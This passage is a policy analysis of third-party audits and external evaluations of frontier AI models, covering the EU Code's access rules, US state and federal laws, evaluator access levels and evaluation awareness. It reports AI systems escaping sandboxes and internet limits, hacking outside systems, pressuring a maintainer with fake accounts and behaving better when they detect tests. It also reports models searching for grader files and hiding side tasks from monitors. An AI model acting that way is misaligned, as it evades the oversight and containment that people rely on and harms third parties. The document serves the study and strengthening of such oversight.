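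The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, has suggested what "appropriate" might mean. It considers third-party assessment particularly valuable when a model is approaching or has reached an important capability threshold, or when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard. It also considers outside assessment useful in highly specialised or classified fields, where the developer may lack the data or expertise. If a company's framework listed these circumstances as triggers for outside assessment, an auditor could check whether the company had followed it.

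Signatories have already accepted a firmer duty, under Appendix 3.5, for models they place on the EU market. The loose wording therefore matters most for models the appendix does not cover, such as those a company uses only internally.

### California

California legislators have twice proposed annual audits of AI developers, but neither proposal became law. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026 to perform an "independent audit of compliance" with its safety provisions, according to a summary by the legislation tracker LegiPlex. The state's Attorney General could have requested the unredacted report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

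Its successor, SB 53, had a similar clause in July 2025. According to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025), the clause would have required developers to undergo annual audits of compliance with their own safety protocols, starting only in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the clause before passing the bill.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure instead. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and mitigations. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. They can lawfully answer that none were, but the rule still has some use because anyone can compare the companies' answers, and a materially false one would break the law.

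In September 2026 California enacted two laws on outside evaluators. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess AI systems. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary, meaning that no developer has to use a designated organisation. The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

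An earlier version of SB 813 came closer to separating the two questions in the Alder case. According to a California Assembly analysis, a state commission would have written minimum compliance standards, covering whether a system met California's legal requirements, and "advanced safety standards", covering whether it went substantially beyond them. Only auditors who qualified as verification organisations could have assessed systems against the advanced standards. Under the law as passed, working groups will help to identify safety standards, so California can designate an organisation as competent before anyone has decided which standards it should use to assess models.

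California may soon go further. On 23 November 2026, Newsom announced that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he leaves office. The proposals would require outside oversight of large developers and let the state order an emergency shutdown (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 1 December that McNerney has proposed state safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "independent verification" into law. A mandatory evaluation against a state standard would be a much stronger check than anything California has now.

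### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also once had an audit clause, but the clause does not seem to have survived. In 2025 the law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, described the bill as requiring independent audits. After amendments that the governor negotiated, the Act closely follows California's SB 53 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Kalkar and colleagues left the Act out of their October 2026 survey of US laws on AI verification and auditing.

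Illinois kept its audit clause. From 2028, SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance" with the relevant section of the law, in the wording quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Kalkar and colleagues add that auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. Their description of the audits as being for "catastrophic risk assessments" is broader than the statute's wording and could suggest that the auditors will test models.

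That section requires developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and their measures against them. An auditor can confirm that the description exists, but the requirement sets no minimum quality for the approach described, so Alder could probably get a clean report in Illinois. Birch would do worse wherever the law also requires developers to follow their published frameworks, as California's does.

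### Other states and the federal proposals

Connecticut is trying out verification of AI systems under a May 2026 law that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five organisations to assess systems against state risk standards. Companies volunteer for assessment, and certification would help them in court without shielding them entirely from liability, according to the Institute for Law & AI in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Virginia has so far only commissioned a study of whether such organisations would be useful.

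Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have put forward two proposals in Congress. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, provides for assessments of frontier models every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would license the assessors. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce.

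Both proposals give government a role in setting the standard. A supporter of the June draft, writing in the Washington Examiner, contrasted an audit of whether a lab had kept its word with an "independent crash test" of the product. Under the draft, CAISI would decide what level of risk is acceptable, together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, so Alder could no longer choose its own figure of 60 per cent. The FRONTIER AI Act would have CAISI develop evaluation frameworks and standards, and its strength would depend on these documents, which have not been written yet.

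The White House has meanwhile obtained a voluntary accord from six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in September in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. External assessors are to check whether a company's controls work, as well as whether they exist. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, because the accord does not define who may conduct them or what independence requires. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap she identifies is real.

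The table compares these provisions. The details of the state laws and congressional proposals come mainly from Kalkar and colleagues.

| Provision | Who or what outsiders or officials examine | Standard | Examiner | Timing and disclosure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks | The company's models | Mainly the company's own | External parties | "As appropriate"; company largely controls publication | In use |
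| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | The company's models | Mainly the company's own | Third parties | "When available and feasible"; company largely controls publication | In use |
| California SB 53 | Nothing compulsory; developers disclose their use of outsiders | None for outside reviews | Anyone the developer chooses | Public disclosure with each new frontier model | In force |
| California SB 813 | Would-be verification organisations | Expertise, independence, documented methods | Government Operations Agency | Designation by 2028 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
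| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Independence, transparency, integrity | Government Operations Agency | Registration by 2029 | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory outside audit | None for outside reviews | Anyone the developer chooses | Public disclosure by developers | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The duties in the law, including a published framework | Competent, financially independent third party | Every year from 2028 | Enacted; audits not yet due |
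| Connecticut HB 5222 | AI systems whose companies volunteer | State risk and harm standards | Up to five approved organisations | When a company volunteers; it may use the result in court | Enacted as a pilot |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody; the state studies the idea | None | State technology commission | One study | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier models | Acceptable risk as CAISI defines it | Organisations with a CAISI licence | Every six months | Discussion draft |
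| FRONTIER AI Act | Very large frontier developers | Whether they are mitigating catastrophic risks | Organisations with a Commerce Department licence | Every six months | Introduced in Congress |
| White House accord | The signatories' internal controls | Not defined | Outside auditors or evaluators | Board committee oversees findings | Voluntary |

Illinois is the only state in the table that requires frontier developers to undergo regular outside review. That review is a compliance audit, and none is required before 2028. No US state currently requires developers to let outsiders test a frontier model before release.

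### What audits can reach and model tests cannot

A test of a model can't show whether thieves could steal its parameters, or what happens inside the company when the safety team objects to a launch. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders should therefore examine the whole organisation. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. They say risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it.

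An incident at OpenAI in 2026 supports them. Charnock and colleagues recount that during internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most outside evaluators test a model before its release by sending it inputs through an online interface. Such testing might have shown that the models were good at hacking, but not that OpenAI's containment was too weak to hold them.

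A compliance auditor would have found that weakness only if a rule covered containment. If a framework doesn't address a company's internal use of AI, its auditor has nothing to check there, however much access the company allows. Audits can cover more than model tests can, but they check only what the standard includes.

Audits also have the advantage that their findings can lead to specific actions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington digital rights non-profit, noted in a report on AI auditing that assessing a system against defined standards can be very effective at this (CDT, 2025). Such an assessment may trigger compulsory repairs or decide whether a product reaches the market.

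In the example of the two invented companies, Birch has little to dispute if its rule allows ten people to copy the parameters and 45 could. Alder has much more room to dispute the biosecurity group's result, and some of its objections might be right. It can object that 20 participants are very few, that the harmless procedure was a poor substitute for a dangerous one, and that real users would have faced account monitoring as well as the filter.

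A good review would therefore do both. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that an assessment of any AI system should cover how people build and run it as well as the outcomes. At Alder, reviewers would check whether the staff had followed the procedure and whether the procedure predicts anything about misuse.

### Grading how much an audit proves

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean more than a compliance check. Their auditors would have secure access to confidential information, verify the company's safety claims, and judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Best practice is the standard that matters for Alder, because a multiple-choice quiz can satisfy its policy and still fall well short of how competent biosecurity testers work. Auditors could also define their own measures and criteria instead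 of confirming results on tests the company had picked.

Because audits vary in reliability, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as the starting point for frontier AI generally. At the lower levels, an auditor relies more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on trust in the company and examines risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusions.

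A low-level audit of Birch might never examine who can copy the parameters, or might accept the company's answer that ten people can. An auditor at AAL-2 would have better grounds to ask for the access records and interview the engineers. Only an auditor at the top level could be confident that Birch had not doctored the records.

The levels measure how sure the auditor can be of a conclusion, not how demanding the standard is. If an auditor with perfect access checked Alder against Alder's framework alone, the auditor could be nearly certain that Alder had followed its rule, but the rule would still be bad. Brundage and colleagues guard against this with the wider yardsticks, and they list the danger that auditing "devolves into a checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems to solve. If a legislature copied the levels into law without the yardsticks, audits would show very reliably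 whether companies had followed their own frameworks, but not whether those frameworks were adequate.

### Objections about scope and purpose

CDT supports outside assessment in principle but doubts that the current proposals will make it useful. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a poorly built system could overlook the mechanisms that matter most for risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

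Connecticut illustrates the worry about protecting companies, because certification there can help a company in a civil case. If the standard resembled Alder's framework, a company could present a clean report in court after its model had helped someone cause harm. CDT has also warned of capture, in which an industry gains control over those who oversee it, and of "regulatory moats", rules that large firms can afford to satisfy but smaller rivals can't, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

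*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, a companion CDT paper by the same researchers, notes that model evaluations also lack settled standards. It is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and there is little agreement on the main risks or how they might arise. A legislature therefore can't avoid the problem of weak standards just by requiring model tests instead of compliance audits.

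Kalkar and colleagues object to the focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risk. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a few specified causes. Almost all the harm that AI does today falls below that threshold. They think the current proposals confuse whom to evaluate with whose decisions the evidence should serve. A hospital or an employer that buys an AI system needs to know how it will perform with its own staff and data, and a pre-release test for weapons knowledge won't show that. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so a wider remit would also mean more work for their field.

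This objection is persuasive as a criticism of US policy but weaker against the Code, which is designed to address systemic risks, while the AI Act has separate rules for uses such as hiring. A second part of the objection applies to both. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers' priorities heavily shape the questions, methods and access in current evaluations, so a review can look independent while running largely on the developer's terms. Under the Code, the developer also chooses the misuse scenarios and sets its own risk tiers. An outside team can test honestly and skilfully within those choices and still miss a wrong assumption behind them.

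Their remedy is to limit each finding to a stated scope. Before testing, the evaluators would record the question, the version of the system, its intended use and the evidence they need. Their final report would list the connected tools and safeguards they had covered, and everything they had left out. If the biosecurity group tested Alder's model with a search tool in March, nobody could cite the result in September as evidence about a version that Alder had since connected to laboratory robots.

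## What evaluators can see, and for how long

A skilled biosecurity group can miss a dangerous ability if the developer gives it a heavily filtered version of the model for only three days. Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* guards against this by specifying the access, information, time and resources that evaluators need. But the wording leaves much room for dispute, and some outside evaluators have had far less time than the Code gives as an example.

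### What counts as adequate

Adequate access includes, "as appropriate", a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt), gradients (which measure how small changes inside the model would alter its output) and logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next word). Evaluators may also need the chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version.

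The information for evaluators includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message), relevant training data, test sets and earlier evaluation results. Evaluators need enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix bugs, run the tests and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of a period appropriate for most risks and methods. The resources evaluators need include enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and engineers who can spot a bug or a refusal that makes the model look less capable than it is.

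Some evaluators doubt that this standard covers them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes it as a standard for in-house teams. Apollo specialises in detecting deception by AI models and wrote the post with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. The post's reading seems too narrow, because Appendix 3 also covers outside evaluations, and Appendix 3.4 explicitly lets developers rely on outside evaluators' assurances about staffing.

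The phrase "as appropriate" is a bigger problem, because a developer can use it to justify giving less access or time. If an evaluator asks for activations to check whether a model is hiding what it knows about biology, the developer can reply that the test consists of written questions, so the written answers are enough. It can add that access to internals would put the model's security at risk, which it is supposed to take into account under Appendix 3.4. If the evaluator asks for four weeks, the developer can reply that rerunning last year's tests takes one. Sometimes the developer will be right, because repeating an old test takes much less time than designing a new one.

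The Code's glossary clarifies "appropriate" only slightly. Something is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through "best practices", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Best practices are those that the developers of these models accept as best. If they all came to accept one week of outside testing as best, that could arguably become best practice.

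Other parts of the Code give evaluators better arguments for access. According to the first recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what the relevant misusers could do. If criminals could retrain a model on their own data to remove its refusals, the evaluators' tests must reflect that, which is hardly possible without similar access.

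### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to make these terms concrete in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026). They treat model access, information and time separately, because a developer can be generous with one and strict with another. (The GovAI paper on embedded assessments is a separate work with the same first author.)

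Evaluators' access to the model ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. Developers can also disclose minimal, substantial or comprehensive information about each of the following: the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, their internal evaluations and their safeguards. A developer might say only that its internal tests found nothing contradictory (minimal), explain how it ran them (substantial) or hand over the full reports and transcripts (comprehensive).

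The paper combines these into three access levels and matches each to one of the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

| Level and standard | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can establish | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: "best practice" | Outputs and chains of thought; helpful-only version and snapshots from training; filters that can be switched off; outline of training topics; details of safeguards; at least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and a rough measure of ability | Abilities that prompting alone does not bring out; how the developer reached its own results |
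| AL2: "state of the art" | AL1, plus fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's examples), word probabilities, filter responses and a detailed account of internal test methods | A more reliable estimate of the model's full abilities; how well safeguards resist targeted attacks | Most of what happens inside the model; full records of internal tests |
| AL3: "more innovative" | AL2, plus full activations and gradients, direct access to filters, full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | Some hidden behaviours; whether the developer's reported results match its records | Anything that current methods cannot read from the internals; most of the company's conduct |

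A developer's claim about biological risk may depend on a filter that blocks dangerous questions. At AL1, an evaluator can try to get such questions past the filter, then switch it off to see what the model would have answered. At AL2, the evaluator also sees the filter's response to each attempt. If one wording scores 0.9 for danger and another 0.6, the evaluator knows to develop the second. At AL3, the evaluator can test the filter separately from the model and see the score at which it starts to block.

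AL1 gives evaluators more access than the label "black-box" suggests. Charnock and colleagues infer part of it from Measure 3.5, which already provides the least-safeguarded version of the model and its chains of thought after release. They argue that evaluators should also get both before release, since the security risk and cost are likely to be similar. This is sensible, because otherwise a university group that applied after the launch could see more than the evaluators the developer had appointed to test the model before it.

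The paper is less consistent about time. It describes the time at AL1 as minimal and too short to design new tests, but specifies at least 20 business days. In places it calls the 20 days a requirement, although the Code gives them only as an example. By the paper's definition, a one-week evaluation falls below even AL1, however much of the model the evaluator can see.

More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. Seeing word probabilities can save an evaluator time, because a precise result takes fewer attempts. But an evaluator with one week will hardly benefit from thousands of pages of internal reports. And an evaluator who has read all the training data may still fail to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) from outputs alone.

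### How many attempts it takes

Some dangerous behaviour is so rare that evaluators may need thousands of attempts to see it once. If a behaviour appears with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a model sabotages a certain kind of software task once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who runs the task 500 times has about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^500) of seeing any sabotage, so the test will probably miss it. With 3,000 attempts, the chance is about 95 per cent. If customers then run a million such tasks a day, the model will sabotage about 1,000 of them.

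By the same formula, an evaluator who finds no sabotage in 500 attempts can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of sabotage is below about 6 in 1,000. That might be good enough for a chatbot's minor errors, but not for sabotage by an agent that writes security software.

Attempts also take time. If each task lasts two hours and the developer lets the evaluator run 50 copies at once, 500 attempts take 20 hours and 3,000 take five days. An evaluator with less than a week would have to start the 3,000 attempts almost immediately, with no time to discover that a bug had spoiled the first thousand. A larger computing budget would help, which is why Appendix 3.4 mentions parallel runs and reruns.

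For the longest tasks, evaluators may make only a handful of attempts. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated cyberattacks, with ten attempts at each. The model completed one attack in six of its ten attempts and the other in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are enough to detect an ability that works 30 per cent of the time, since the chance of ten failures in a row is under 3 per cent. But a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 60 per cent of such tests, and it would still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

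Grey-box access can sometimes spare evaluators from running the same test many times. A model chooses each word according to probabilities, and an evaluator who can read these can calculate how likely a particular answer is. If the model gives each of the first three words of a forbidden answer a probability of 10 per cent in turn, that opening has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The evaluator can calculate this from one pass through the model. This method works less well for sabotage that unfolds over two hours, because the model could carry it out in a great many ways.

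All these calculations assume that the evaluator has chosen a task on which the behaviour can occur. If the model sabotages only tasks that mention a certain company, and no test mentions that company, even a million attempts won't reveal the sabotage.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". Suppose the model in the example recognises 90 per cent of tests and never sabotages a task when it does. The rate of sabotage in testing falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and 3,000 attempts have only a 26 per cent chance of revealing it. The evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts to get back to 95 per cent, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

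Models recognise some tests, and the share they recognise seems to be growing. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), put it at 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for later experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" to find out how a test would score them.

An experiment on OpenAI's o3 shows how much this can matter. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Apollo reports that the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An ordinary test would have understated the problem by almost half, but it would still have detected the problem because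 o3 often misbehaved even when it suspected a test.

Reading a model's chain of thought reveals only some of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of this awareness in both Mythos Preview's written reasoning and its activations. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8 per cent of cases, but its activations suggested unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent. Using a different technique, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16 per cent of the time. The gap between the two techniques suggests that nobody can yet measure unspoken awareness precisely, but both revealed far more of it than the written reasoning.

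The written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

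A model that believes it is being tested does not always behave better. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, but that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the episode in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said this would harm real people.

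Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence that a model doesn't act as intended, even if the model thought that nothing was real. Their advice matters for outside evaluators in particular, because a developer could easily contest an awkward finding by arguing that the model was only playing along.

### What deeper access could add

With access to activations, an evaluator can look for signs that a model recognises a test even when it doesn't mention one. An evaluator who can also alter the activations, which is called steering, can check how the model behaves when it is less likely to treat a test as a test. An outsider who sees only outputs can't do this. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to weaken the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour became more common.

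Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders who test for loss of control to get at least the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and the relevant tools. It also wants them to be able to use steering if the developer uses it in its own tests. More generally, Apollo proposes that outsiders get whatever kinds of access the developer's own tests relied on, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it or that an alternative would work as well.

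Apollo calls this access state of the art, but Charnock and colleagues placed white-box access beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed commercial model. Which definition applies could affect what a signatory must give its evaluators. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and does not require that outsiders have already used a method. By May 2026 Anthropic had used both techniques on its own models, which supports Apollo's view, at least for loss of control. Apollo's business is this kind of testing, so it would benefit from the wider definition. The AI Office could settle this in guidance, as Apollo suggests.

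Whether external evaluators can challenge a safety claim depends partly on whether they have the same access to the model as the developer. If the developer's best evidence that a model isn't deceptive comes from the model's activations, an evaluator who sees only text can't reproduce or refute that evidence. The evaluator can report that the model behaved well in text-based tests, which the developer already knew.

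### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

The table covers release testing and some later tests. The 2025 details come from Charnock and colleagues, and the 2026 details come from system cards, evaluators' posts and press reports. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the institute's first tests of that model, and online notes on the model's system card, titled *METR*, describe METR's. A dash means the detail is unclear.

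| Model | Evaluator | Time allowed | Version and access | Limits and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | External evaluators | One week | Before release | — |
| An OpenAI model (2025) | METR | — | OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own | METR relied on OpenAI's word for this |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and AISI | Less than a week | Before release | Apollo feared that low deception rates might reflect awareness of being tested |
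| Claude Mythos Preview (April and May 2026) | AISI | — | Two successive versions; cyber tests | Ten attempts at each simulated attack in May |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | METR | — | Snapshot from before release; tests of AI research | One unpublished machine-learning task |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | METR | — | Tests of AI research | — |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | AISI | — | Simulated cyberattacks | — |
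| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR and others | — | Versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both | Anthropic ran most evaluations itself |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AISI | None before release | None | Anthropic gave no reason |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | METR and AISI | — | — | — |

The known access periods are all a week or less, at most about a quarter of the time the Code gives as an example. Charnock and colleagues give the period for Sonnet 4.5 as one week in one place and less than a week in another. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, after the duties had taken effect but before the Commission could enforce them. A week might have been enough to rerun existing tests, but not to investigate a surprising result like Apollo's. The model seldom deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, and Apollo wanted to know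 whether that was because it was honest or because it had detected that it was being tested.

Evaluators may have been given more time since then, but there is little public evidence for 2026. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. In its general account of external testing for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the versions it provided but not how many days evaluators had, so readers can't tell whether evaluators had time to do more than run their standard tests. Publishing the number of days would not reveal a trade secret.

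The record on access to model versions looks better. Anthropic's evaluators could test a model without its harmlessness training. Appendix 3.4 envisages this kind of access, and testing a filtered public product can't replace it. Anthropic also states that input from outsiders contributes to its decisions on risk and release.

Anthropic reported in June that METR's results on AI research were consistent with its own conclusions for Mythos 5, and the same was true for Mythos 5.1. This agreement is stronger evidence if METR had a good chance of finding a problem. If two teams each run a test with a 39 per cent chance of revealing sabotage, and the results are independent, both will miss it 37 per cent of the time. If the model recognises both tests, the teams' agreement is even weaker evidence, because both can miss sabotage for the same reason.

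AISI's case shows that a developer can also withdraw access altogether. The institute had run cyber tests for the Opus 5 release in July, according to Anthropic. In September, however, Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute while granting access to similar US organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Anthropic did not explain the decision or link it to AISI's findings about the July incident, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

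Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies were withholding new models from the institute. By November AISI was testing Anthropic's models again. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the latest system card, lists separate sections on testing by METR and AISI.

Leaving AISI out did not necessarily breach the Code, because the developer chooses its evaluators and can appoint others who qualify. But AISI had studied the previous model's behaviour in more detail than most outsiders, and a new evaluator would have had to start without that knowledge. Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model may also hesitate to criticise the current one.

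Giving evaluators more days just before release would still leave some risks undetected. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before any release test. Partly for this reason, six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

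### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about security. An evaluator who can see word probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's design, such as the size of its internal layers, and access to activations and gradients makes this easier. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Information about safeguards is also sensitive, because a list of wordings that get past a biology filter would help the people the filter is meant to stop.

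A dishonest evaluator could also misuse a helpful-only version, for example to plan a cyberattack, and the 2026 incidents show that honest evaluators can have accidents. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders from AISI's test environment. While a different partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. These cases give developers a good reason to check an evaluator's containment before handing over a powerful model, but a weaker reason to refuse access, since OpenAI's own internal testing led to a similar failure and AISI has since tightened its security, sandboxing and monitoring.

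The remaining reasons are practical. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, and the people who know the model best are usually busy preparing its release. A long test can delay the launch, and its results can go out of date if the model changes during testing. In May 2026, only a month after Mythos Preview's announcement, AISI tested a later version that completed a simulated attack no model had completed before. A report based only on the earlier version would have understated what the later one could do.

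Evaluators also have secrets to protect, especially the questions in their private test sets. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore describe a problem of "mutual privacy", in which developers and evaluators each need to protect confidential information from the other.

### Remedies and their costs

Most proposed remedies let evaluators use a model's internals but not copy the model. The simplest is an interface through which an evaluator can request activations or run a fine-tuning job while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine the security threats to such remote evaluations and the safeguards against them. But someone has to build and maintain the interface, and it may lack a function needed for an unusual experiment. A developer that already has such tools for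 its own researchers would have less to build, which strengthens the argument for parity.

Cryptography and special hardware offer stronger protection but are harder to use. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where a test can run without either side seeing the other's secrets, but current versions require all parties to be online at the same time. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a given test on a given model without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become more efficient at large scale and easier to operate before developers can rely on them widely.

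Other industries use more conventional methods. Evaluators can work at the developer's offices, read documents in a supervised room, and use temporary accounts that give access only to the files they need. These measures take staff time on both sides. Confidentiality agreements take little, but they can prevent an evaluator from publishing the details others need to judge the work.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend audit trails that record what evaluators do on the developer's servers. This could conflict with the evaluators' need for privacy, because a complete log would contain their test questions, which Appendix 3.5 bars the developer from storing or analysing without permission. The two sides could agree to log who connected, when, and which files they accessed, but not the questions and answers. The developer would then find it harder to notice an evaluator misusing the model.

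Another proposal is to let one trusted outsider examine sensitive internals and publish only a conclusion. Apollo Research argues that this would make a developer's claims more credible without exposing its secrets. It would suit a narrow question, such as whether a training run rewarded a model for deceiving its users. But readers would have to trust the outsider because they couldn't check the evidence. Apollo also concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can.

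Common standards could reduce the time that companies and evaluators spend negotiating. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluation, has published one called AEF-1. According to the summary of AEF-1 in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need at least open-ended freedom to query the model and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over their methods and how they present the results. A contract based on such a standard would still have to specify how many days are enough.

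Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" today because interfaces, contracts and ordinary security practices can address most of the risk. This seems right for model access, since AI companies had already offered fine-tuning and word probabilities in some form. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safeguards to attack, along with details of how they work. No one had to invent anything to do this, although the developers may have trusted government bodies more than they would a small private group.

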